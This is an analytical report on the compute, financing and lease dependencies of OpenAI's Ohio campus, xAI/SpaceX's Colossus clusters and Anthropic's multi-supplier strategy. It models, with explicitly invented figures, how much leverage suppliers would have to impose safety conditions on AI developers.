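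Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75%. At that margin, one generation would yield $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, more than Nvidia's maximum liability under the guarantees. Nvidia hopes to sell several generations over 20 years. The guarantees look cheap against those profits, but less so because OpenAI would probably default in a slump, when Nvidia's other customers were also cutting back and the buildings were hard to let.

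Nvidia says the financing is not circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. OpenAI says it will pay from revenue, cash flow and money raised from investors. SiliconANGLE describes Nvidia as a major investor in both OpenAI and SB Energy, so some of Nvidia's money could well come back to it as chip sales. When reports in July put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026).

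The contract gives Nvidia control as well as sales. SB Energy and OpenAI's affiliate may not amend the lease or the power contracts without Nvidia's written consent. Nvidia decides whether to rescue the lease after a default, and it can put a tenant of its choice into the building. The contract also provides for Nvidia-owned equipment on the site and gives Nvidia the right to enter and remove it. If Nvidia leased chips to OpenAI instead of selling them, it could therefore threaten to remove them. That would be unusually strong leverage for a chip supplier, which normally loses its power over a customer once it delivers the chips. Nvidia has not announced such a lease for Ohio.

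These powers may not last for 20 years, because the guarantee ends early if OpenAI or its affiliate reaches a specified credit rating or provides a suitable bank guarantee instead. If its finances improve, OpenAI could therefore do without Nvidia's backing, but the published terms do not make clear whether it could then also bring in other companies' chips.

### Who could stop or delay OpenAI

SB Energy has a landlord's formal rights but would find them hard to use. Unlike a cloud company, it would have to wait out notice and grace periods, and it could not end the lease before Nvidia had made its choice. It would also be acting against a customer that holds warrants in it and on which its contracted income of over $400 billion largely depends. SB Energy could delay OpenAI more easily by building slowly, but it collects rent only on finished capacity, so it would also delay its own income.

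Lenders have power mainly before construction starts. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, reported that the financing structure was still undefined in August, and OpenAI says the development depends on financing being in place. SB Energy also hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion from its stock market listing, which may slip to December or into next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. A single bank that insisted on a safety condition could be replaced, but investors and banks that all wanted the same guarantee held up the project until they got it.

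Nvidia was in a strong position in August because SB Energy had agreed to sign the lease if and only if Nvidia signed the guarantee, so Nvidia could have blocked the deal. The bargaining model illustrates how a bank's leverage differs from a guarantor's. Suppose that switching funders costs OpenAI $0.5 billion and each month of delay costs it $0.3 billion (both figures are invented). If a bank threatens to withdraw and OpenAI's side would need two months to replace it, OpenAI would accept a condition costing up to $1.1 billion. If the only available guarantor threatens to withdraw and finding another would take a year, the limit is $4.1 billion. OpenAI would therefore reject a $2 billion safety condition from the bank but accept it from Nvidia, provided that it believed the threat.

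Nvidia gave up most of that leverage when it signed. The guarantee now binds it for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and if a conflict drove OpenAI into default, Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee and lose chip sales as well. Nvidia could still put pressure on OpenAI by delivering chips late, because OpenAI cannot put another company's chips into the Ohio buildings and would probably owe rent on finished buildings that stood empty. But Nvidia would give up revenue every month it delayed, so OpenAI would have good reason to doubt that the delay would last.

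Nvidia also has an option to support the other 3.75 gigawatts. If it does not use that option, OpenAI has to find a different guarantor, according to SB Energy's filing as reported by SiliconANGLE. Few companies could credibly promise tens of billions of dollars over two decades. This seems to be a private company's best remaining chance to ask for a safety condition in Ohio, and Nvidia's leverage will decline as OpenAI's credit improves.

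Public bodies can delay the project regardless of OpenAI's credit rating. In a notice to the federal permitting council, SB Energy asked for help getting an individual permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Department of Energy controls part of the campus's land. The first 800 megawatts will largely use existing lines, but OpenAI says the site needs new power plants and transmission beyond that. Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) puts the planned gas plant at 9.2 gigawatts and $33 billion. A delay to any of this could hold back most of the campus without affecting OpenAI's computing in Abilene.

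OpenAI therefore now depends on several companies that can each delay some of its projects, instead of on Microsoft alone, which could stop almost any of them. Oracle comes closest to Microsoft's old position because it owns the computers at five of the eight sites. But it has no contractual right like Microsoft's to keep OpenAI from buying elsewhere, and no announced veto over OpenAI's corporate decisions.

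### The conditions that others obtained

Neither the companies' announcements about Ohio nor the legible parts of the Nvidia guarantee set conditions on how OpenAI trains, tests or releases its models. The blacked-out passages appear to concern mostly prices, periods and remedies, but they or the leases could still contain a safety term. Breaching a safety term in a lease would not by itself trigger the guarantee, because only insolvency and missed payments do. To add such a term later, SB Energy would need the consent of both Nvidia and OpenAI.

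OpenAI did accept conditions on other subjects. It promised that the project would pay for its own energy and grid upgrades, use a cooling system that recirculates its water, and give local workers priority. It will publish a yearly report on hiring, water and energy, and it added $40 million to a community fund that SB Energy had started with the same amount. Local people can obstruct a data center and cost its tenant money. Lordstown, for example, has banned future data centers. OpenAI presented these terms as its own principles, so it is hard to know how many it would have offered without that pressure. They do show that a data-center deal can include public reporting duties unrelated to rent.

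On November 3, 2026, American voters approved dozens of ballot measures restricting data centers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* set out a "National Community Compact" with similar promises about electricity, water and noise. Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes the company as making these commitments "at the campuses we own and operate".

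Taken literally, the phrase covers none of the eight sites in the table. SB Energy will own and operate the buildings in Pike County, and OpenAI has not announced that it owns any of the others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* reports that the compact applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, which fits these facts better. OpenAI may be planning to try ownership again or using "own" loosely for sites that others build to its design. Neither article names a campus that OpenAI owns, so the phrase is weak evidence that the company no longer depends on landlords.

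## xAI's Colossus: a self-built cluster rented to rivals

OpenAI leases almost all of its sites, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, built its own. Because xAI built its first cluster, Colossus 1, in Memphis in 2024, no cloud company could cut off Grok's training there. Since May 2026, xAI has rented out all of Colossus 1 and part of a larger cluster nearby. Its main tenants are Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok.

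### Two clusters and a power plant

Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. xAI later moved its own training to Colossus 2, which had about 550,000 GPUs in mid-2026 by robonomics's count in *SpaceX*. The company reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Five months earlier, Epoch AI had found only 0.6 gigawatts running at OpenAI's Stargate sites.

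xAI could build this fast partly because it brought its own electricity. Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, and its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a lawsuit against the company, xAI installed the plant's gas turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and by April 2026 it had at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Buyers of some large gas turbines now wait more than five years, by an Oak Ridge estimate that The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* mentions.

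Building at this pace cost far more than Grok earned. In 2025 xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. In February 2026 Musk merged it into SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June, and Musk still controls it. The AI business is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX.AI.

### The fight over the turbines

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act on April 14, 2026, alleging that xAI had built and run the Southaven plant without the required air permits. xAI replied that the turbines were "mobile" and so exempt. Mississippi's environmental regulator had seemed to agree in July 2025, because xAI would keep the turbines on flatbed trailers and use them only temporarily. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal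 Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and let the case proceed. The NAACP had asked on May 6 for a preliminary injunction to stop the alleged violations while the case continues (Wright 2026, *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act*), but Brown had not yet decided whether to grant it.

The injunction matters much more than the fines. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted one violation a day, a full year of fines would cost SpaceX about $45 million, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's rent ($41 million) under the terms published in June. An injunction could take away 495 megawatts, 29% of the computing capacity that SpaceX reported for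 September, although SpaceX might be able to replace some of that power.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that it threatened national security "by seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026)). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for targeting and intelligence. Judge Brown denied the request on October 19 and wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant to the case.

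This dispute is about air pollution, and nobody in it has asked xAI to change how it trains or tests Grok. But a court could cut off xAI's computing at Colossus 2, as a cloud company can cut off a tenant's. The Justice Department's intervention also suggests that selling to the military can give a developer some protection from local opponents and regulators, even if it did not work this time.

### What SpaceX still depends on

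SpaceX's S-1 and later reports name many parties that could slow its AI business. The table lists the main ones.

| Party | Size of the dependence | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and a few other chip suppliers | SpaceX's AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on chips and everything else | Decline or delay new orders |
| Valor Equity Partners, which leases equipment to the AI business | More than $20 billion in lease obligations | Refuse new leases, or act on missed payments |
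| Suppliers of turbines and batteries | At least 495 megawatts of turbines; $697 million of Tesla batteries | Delay new capacity |
| Courts and environmental regulators | Permits for the Southaven plant | Stop the turbines or limit their use |
| The largest customer, reportedly Anthropic | 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Leave after giving notice |

SpaceX has little protection if its chip suppliers refuse to sell to it. According to the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, SpaceX has no long-term contracts with them and buys all its GPUs "on a purchase-order basis". SpaceX doesn't have to keep buying, but no supplier has promised it chips for next year. If Nvidia turned down its next order, SpaceX would fall behind as its rivals installed newer chips. Musk wants to make chips himself, which might eventually change this.

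The Valor leases work much like a loan, because SpaceX gets the equipment immediately and pays for it over time. They are the largest known case of SpaceX's AI business depending financially on one firm. Even so, Valor is unlikely to put outside pressure on SpaceX, for example by imposing a safety condition that Musk opposes. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is close to Musk and sits on SpaceX's board, the latter reported in World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. Fortune (2026) reports that the S-1 does not disclose whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases. One expert it interviewed, Willens, said the payments could amount to a "disguised dividend" if Valor charges more than an unrelated firm would.

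SpaceX has also warned investors about the Southaven lawsuit, which puts required permits at risk, according to Moneywise.

### From builder to landlord

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. In February, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil."

Reporters and analysts have given several compatible explanations for the deal. One is that Grok had too few users to fill the data center, while Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research put Grok's annual revenue at under $1 billion and Anthropic's at more than $40 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. Another is that a big AI customer would make SpaceX more attractive to investors just before its listing. A third is that Colossus 1 was hard for SpaceX to use itself. Constantin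 (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transfer delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers.

Google signed a similar contract on June 5 for about 110,000 GPUs. A third tenant, the AI developer Reflection AI, agreed later in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). By then Anthropic's contract had grown from the 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 to about 325,000 across both clusters.

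### Conflicting accounts of the lease

The companies and Musk have described the length of the Anthropic deal in four different ways. The table adds the Google contract for comparison. The earliest end dates assume that one side gives notice as soon as it is allowed to.

| Contract and account | Monthly fee | First notice | Earliest end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, in SpaceX's public S-1 of May 20 | $1.25 billion through May 2029, less in May and June 2026 | At any time, 90 days ahead | Mid-August 2026 |
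| Anthropic, in Musk's posts of late May | Not given | After 180 days, 90 days ahead | Late January 2027, if taken literally |
| Anthropic, in SpaceX's amended S-1 of June 1 | As in May | After three months, 90 days ahead | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, in its own S-1 of October 26 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, with terms into 2029 | January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another, 90 days ahead | April 2027 for one; between late May and late June 2027 for the other |
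| Google, in SpaceX's filing of June 5 | $920 million from October 2026 through June 2029, less before that | After December 31, 2026, 90 days ahead | About April 1, 2027 |

The first version of SpaceX's filing led to headlines about a three-year deal, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk then denied that SpaceX had committed itself for years. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him describing a 180-day lease that either side could cancel "thereafter" with 90 days' notice, which would total 270 days. But SpaceX's amended filing gives an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice, so he was probably counting the notice period as part of the 180 days.

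Musk also wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He said SpaceX would provide "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight".

The October terms gave Anthropic more protection. SpaceX can't give notice until January 2027, whereas under the June terms it could have given notice in August and taken the machines back in November. Anthropic also agreed to pay much more, up to $120.5 billion in total, though it will owe far less if either side leaves early.

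Google's contract also protects it against late delivery. If SpaceX failed to supply the promised GPUs by September 30, Google could, after a one-month grace period, end the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee (Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). Google pays about $11.50 per GPU-hour by robonomics' calculation, and Anthropic paid about $5 under the June terms. Newer chips may explain much of the difference, since Anthropic rents all of the older cluster. Still, robonomics puts Google's price at the high end of the public market, so SpaceX could probably find other tenants fairly easily.

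SpaceX made the same argument to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff asked on May 29 whether it had considered filing the Anthropic contracts publicly. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. According to the reply, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the agreements ended, and either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

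SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic because it wanted to keep the contracts private. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the customer was Anthropic.

### The right to reclaim the compute

In May, shortly after Anthropic announced the deal, Musk claimed in a reply on X that SpaceX had kept a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". On its face, such a right is close to what advocates of third-party leverage hope for. OpenAI's published deals with Microsoft and for the Ohio campus contain no condition that goes as far.

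No published document confirms that the right exists. It was not in the press release, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contained it. The passages that Willison (2026), robonomics and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings cover capacity, fees and notice, but not harm. Outsiders can't check the contracts because SpaceX concluded, and its regulator apparently accepted, that it did not have to file them. A clause granting the right may be in the unpublished text, perhaps as part of ordinary acceptable-use rules, or Musk may have been describing how he would use the right to cancel.

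That right already covers most of what he claimed. Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can take back the compute on 90 days' notice for any reason, so it wouldn't have to prove that Anthropic's AI had harmed anyone. A separate harm clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner.

The bargaining model shows how much sooner would be worth. With notice, the developer can look for other machines before it loses the old ones. If the notice lasts N months and replacement takes T months, with T longer than N, the developer accepts a condition when

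C ≤ S + D × (T − N).

Suppose it costs Anthropic $0.5 billion to switch and $1 billion for each month without the capacity, and replacement takes six months. These figures are again invented and cover the two agreements together.

| SpaceX's threat | Warning (months) | Most Anthropic would bear ($bn) | $2bn condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In November 2026, to cancel as soon as the contract allows | 5 | 1.5 | refuses |
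| From January 2027, to give notice now | 3 | 3.5 | accepts |
| At any time, to reclaim immediately under a harm clause | 0 | 6.5 | accepts |

A harm clause would therefore have made the most difference in late 2026, when SpaceX could not yet give notice. It would still nearly double SpaceX's leverage after that.

### Who would decide what counts as harm

Musk named no judge, no definition of harm and no way for Anthropic to appeal. As he worded it, SpaceX would decide, and he controls SpaceX. His view of Anthropic reversed between February, when he wrote that its AI hated several groups of people, and May, when he reported that nobody there had "set off my evil detector". Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that what matters is "who's running the provision".

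SpaceX would also have little inside information about Anthropic's models. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the contract, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. A compute provider's usage records do not show what a model learned or how it did on safety tests, so SpaceX would probably have to rely on public reports of harm, which come too late to prevent it.

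SpaceX's own interests could bias its decision about whether Anthropic had caused harm. SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance its own need for compute against its customers'. If it ran short of chips, a finding of harm would let it supply Grok and slow down a rival. If it had chips to spare, it would have good reason to overlook real harm, because it would risk losing about $3.1 billion a month in rent once Anthropic pays in full. Most of that rent is profit, since SpaceX has already paid to build the data centers.

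Either bias weakens the condition as a reason for Anthropic to be careful. Spending money on safety helps Anthropic keep its compute only if it makes losing the compute less likely. Let p be the probability that SpaceX reclaims the machines if Anthropic ignores the condition, q the probability if Anthropic complies, and L the loss from a reclaim. Compliance is worth its cost C to Anthropic if

C ≤ (p − q) × L.

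Suppose L is $6.5 billion, as in the last row of the table above, and p is 60%. If SpaceX judges fairly and q is only 10%, Anthropic would spend up to $3.25 billion on complying. But if SpaceX mostly acts when it needs chips, q might be 50%, and Anthropic would spend no more than $0.65 billion. The threat is just as serious in the second case, but Anthropic would do better to spend its money on finding another supplier.

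An independent panel could fix much of this. The contract could name one, as OpenAI and Microsoft did to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and list in advance which test results or incidents would let SpaceX act. It could also bar SpaceX from using the reclaimed machines for Grok for a year, so that SpaceX would gain less from a finding of harm.

### A safety condition or a commercial threat

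There is a fair case for taking Musk at his word. He warned about the dangers of AI for years, and Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, remembers him as "one of the loud voices" who called AI an existential threat. He had no obvious commercial reason to mention harm to humanity, because the cancellation clause already gave SpaceX a way out. A private company can also act faster than a regulator, and even a vague threat might make Anthropic a little more careful.

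The commercial reading explains more of the evidence. SpaceX asked for the short lease, and within weeks of the deal Musk cited a compute shortage as a reason to take the machines back. According to Moore, Musk now talks about AI bringing abundance. SpaceX has not announced any test, report or safety measure that it requires of Anthropic, so Anthropic has no way to show that it is complying. A supplier that wanted safer models would presumably have asked for something before any harm occurred. Musk may well have meant what he wrote, but without such terms his statement serves mainly as a reminder that he can end the lease.

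SpaceX has so far shown no sign of wanting to take back the capacity it rents to Anthropic. On November 11, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A week later, he said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has not announced such an order, and Musk benefits if investors believe demand is strong.

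SpaceX and Anthropic have the same right to leave the agreement, so on paper their leverage over each other is about equal. In practice, their leverage depends on how scarce compute is. Musk said in October that he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 gigawatts online by the end of 2027. If he is right, SpaceX will have a lot of capacity to fill and little reason to evict its largest tenant, and Anthropic will find replacements more easily. He also named power, cooling and electrical equipment as constraints. If these slow construction, SpaceX is most likely to want its chips for Grok when Anthropic would struggle to replace them.

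## Anthropic: many compute suppliers in place of one

At least eight companies, including SpaceX, have agreed to supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Amazon long seemed the most important of them. In April 2026 Anthropic still described Amazon as its main provider for training and critical work, but it has promised Google a larger minimum payment over fewer years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic trained earlier Claude models on Google's and Nvidia's chips, as Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports, so it never depended on Amazon as completely as OpenAI once did on Microsoft.

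### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's S-1 of October 26, 2026 lists the deals below. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compiled their terms. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium chips are Amazon's.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount ($bn) | End | Can Anthropic leave early? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | TPUs | At least 114.5 | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
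| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least 110 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach, as with Google |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom | TPUs, as leased equipment | About 161.2 | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, with notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
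| Lambda | Nvidia | About 41.3 | 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over 20 | Not stated | Only after a serious breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | Further TPUs | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimum purchase commitments. The amount in the last row is less firm because payments depend on how much capacity the providers make available. Most of these commitments are new. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

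Anthropic left its own total blank in October, and press estimates differ because they count different things:

- $475 billion, in Kahn's article, covers cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. Adding chip leases takes his total to as much as $750 billion.
- $518 billion comes from a confidential draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It covers six partners (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's AI business and AMD), some of them at lower amounts than in the public filing. Anthropic must pay about 80% of it regardless of usage or cannot cancel it.
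- $542 billion to $567 billion, the total that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives, adds the further TPUs to $417 billion of agreements from around the start of 2026.
- $782 billion to $807 billion is what Tom's Hardware gets by adding up every row of the table.

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the figure it had previously left blank. Its purchase and lease commitments totaled $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 and much of the rest spread over the years to 2045.

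Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Paying for the later years depends on revenue from customers who, as Kahn points out, can mostly reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

### Running one model on several kinds of chip

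Software written for one accelerator usually runs badly or not at all on another. A compiler has to translate the model's calculations into instructions for the new chip, and engineers often rewrite the most demanding parts by hand. They also have to divide the model among machines with different memory and networks, then check that small rounding differences haven't made its answers worse.

New chips also bring new faults. Semafor reports that Amazon's chip designers once lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend, and an Anthropic employee found a flaw in its compiler in that time. Nvidia has been improving its programming software, Cuda, since 2006, so a developer that leaves Nvidia loses the benefit of that work.

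Anthropic has done much of this work in advance. Its models run on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD should deliver the first chips under its supply agreement in 2027. Anthropic told investors that it manages its chips "as a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each job to the chips that run it most productively, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Anthropic said the software took years and significant investment to build, but has not published the cost.

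Using several kinds of chip shortens T, the time Anthropic needs to replace lost capacity. A developer can adapt its software while it looks for new machines, so T is roughly the longer of the two delays. In an invented example, finding machines takes three months, adapting the software takes nine months and costs $0.5 billion, and each month without the capacity costs another $0.5 billion. A developer tied to one kind of chip would accept a supplier's condition costing up to $5.0 billion. If its software already runs on the other chips and moving costs only $0.1 billion, the limit falls to $1.6 billion. Finding machines may also take less time, because the developer can look for three kinds of chip.

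This flexibility has limits. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by Mint, says that switching chips remains difficult, particularly for training, and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it. A large training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks or months, whereas any machine with a working copy of the model can answer a customer's question. Anthropic warned that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, Hindustan Times reports. A company has reasons to both promote its flexibility and warn about its limits in a prospectus, and both statements are probably true. Anthropic can move some of its work quickly, but not everything it runs on a given cloud.

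Anthropic can also shift chips between training and serving customers. According to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025), Claude was running on a million Trainium 2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier in October 2025. Most served users, but Anthropic used a portion for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose.

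### Suppliers that also sell Claude

While Anthropic was spreading its compute purchases across suppliers, it came to depend more on cloud companies for its sales. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude to a cloud customer, it bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Their fees rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

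A cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic without cutting off its compute, by removing Claude from its catalog or promoting its own models instead. Adding another chip supplier would not replace that sales channel. Sales through the three clouds averaged about $1.3 billion a month in the first half of the year, though Anthropic would lose only part of that because some customers would sign up with it directly.

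In the S-1, Anthropic warned that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and may learn enough about its business to compete with it more effectively. It also told investors that its business could suffer if outside compute is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", Reuters reports. There are signs that some of this has already happened. In October, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports, based on a leaked filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the three companies because they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

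The cloud companies' investments, however, give them a reason not to impose safety conditions that would lower Anthropic's value. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and both have promised more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, according to The Tech Portal. If a safety condition reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, each company would lose at least $2 billion on paper. A serious accident could also destroy much of that value, so the stakes give Amazon and Google some reason to care about safety, but mostly where the danger to Anthropic's own business is clear.

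### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors by setting up its own data centers. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion project with the British company Fluidstack to build sites in Texas, New York and elsewhere. This was its first large infrastructure project without cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Banker.bg's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025). In its S-1, Anthropic calls the wider strategy Anthropic Direct and predicts it will account for a growing share of its compute spending.

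Anthropic will lease, rather than own, most of what it uses there. As Forlini describes the plan, partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers. She puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. This sum may overlap with the Broadcom leases, which also run for five years.

The plan still relies on the suppliers' money. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic also discussed in June having Google guarantee its lease payments. Google would then be in much the same position as Nvidia, which had most of its leverage in Ohio before it signed the guarantee.

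Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The risks Anthropic itself lists include permits, legal challenges, late power connections and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Anthropic therefore depends on utilities and local governments more directly than it did as a cloud customer. Like OpenAI in Ohio, it has made promises to them, and in February it said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

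### If one supplier withdrew

The news site Forkast says Anthropic has an arrangement in which "no single landlord, cloud provider, or hardware vendor controls the bottleneck". The figures in the S-1 allow a rough test of this claim. Comparing total contract values would be misleading because Amazon's contract runs for ten years and SpaceX's for about three, so Tom's Hardware converted the five largest contracts into average yearly payments, using the full monthly rate for SpaceX. Together they came to about $103 billion a year.

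The table shows each supplier's share of that sum. The last column assumes that Anthropic keeps serving its paying customers and absorbs the whole loss by cutting research, training, free access and internal use. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill, which leaves at least 73% for everything else.

| Supplier that withdraws | Average payments ($bn a year) | Share of the five deals | Cut in everything except paid service |
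| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 37.2 | 36% | 50% |
| Broadcom | 32.2 | 31% | 43% |
| Google | 15.6 | 15% | 21% |
| Amazon | 11.0 | 11% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 6.8 | 7% | 9% |
| Google and Broadcom together | 47.9 | 47% | 64% |

The calculation assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute from every supplier, and it includes capacity that the suppliers haven't delivered yet. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic could lose any one supplier and still serve its paying customers. If Amazon refused to supply compute, Anthropic's research would slow but wouldn't come close to stopping.

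Anthropic may have no capacity to spare, since it told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that in the third quarter the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear contracts and were a main cause of its operating loss. That $5 billion is more than its minimum payments to Amazon for an average five-month period. So Anthropic can apparently find a good deal of capacity quickly, but paying that price for long would strain its finances.

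Scarcity makes each supplier valuable but doesn't necessarily let it dictate terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that every percentage point of lost compute costs Anthropic $20 million a month, that replacement takes six months and that moving costs $0.1 billion. Amazon could then impose a condition costing Anthropic up to about $1.4 billion before switching became cheaper, and Google one costing up to $1.9 billion. If replacement took a year, Amazon's limit would rise to $2.7 billion. A long shortage could therefore restore much of the leverage that suppliers lost when Anthropic diversified.

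The fixed commitments protect Anthropic against a sudden cutoff but make it more vulnerable to milder pressure. If Amazon cut Anthropic off in breach of contract, Anthropic could end the deal, stop paying and put the money toward capacity elsewhere. But Amazon could apply pressure without breaching the contract, for example by reserving its spare chips for customers that accept outside testing. Anthropic could not easily respond by leaving. If it left in April 2027, it would still owe roughly $99 billion over the following nine years, assuming equal yearly payments.

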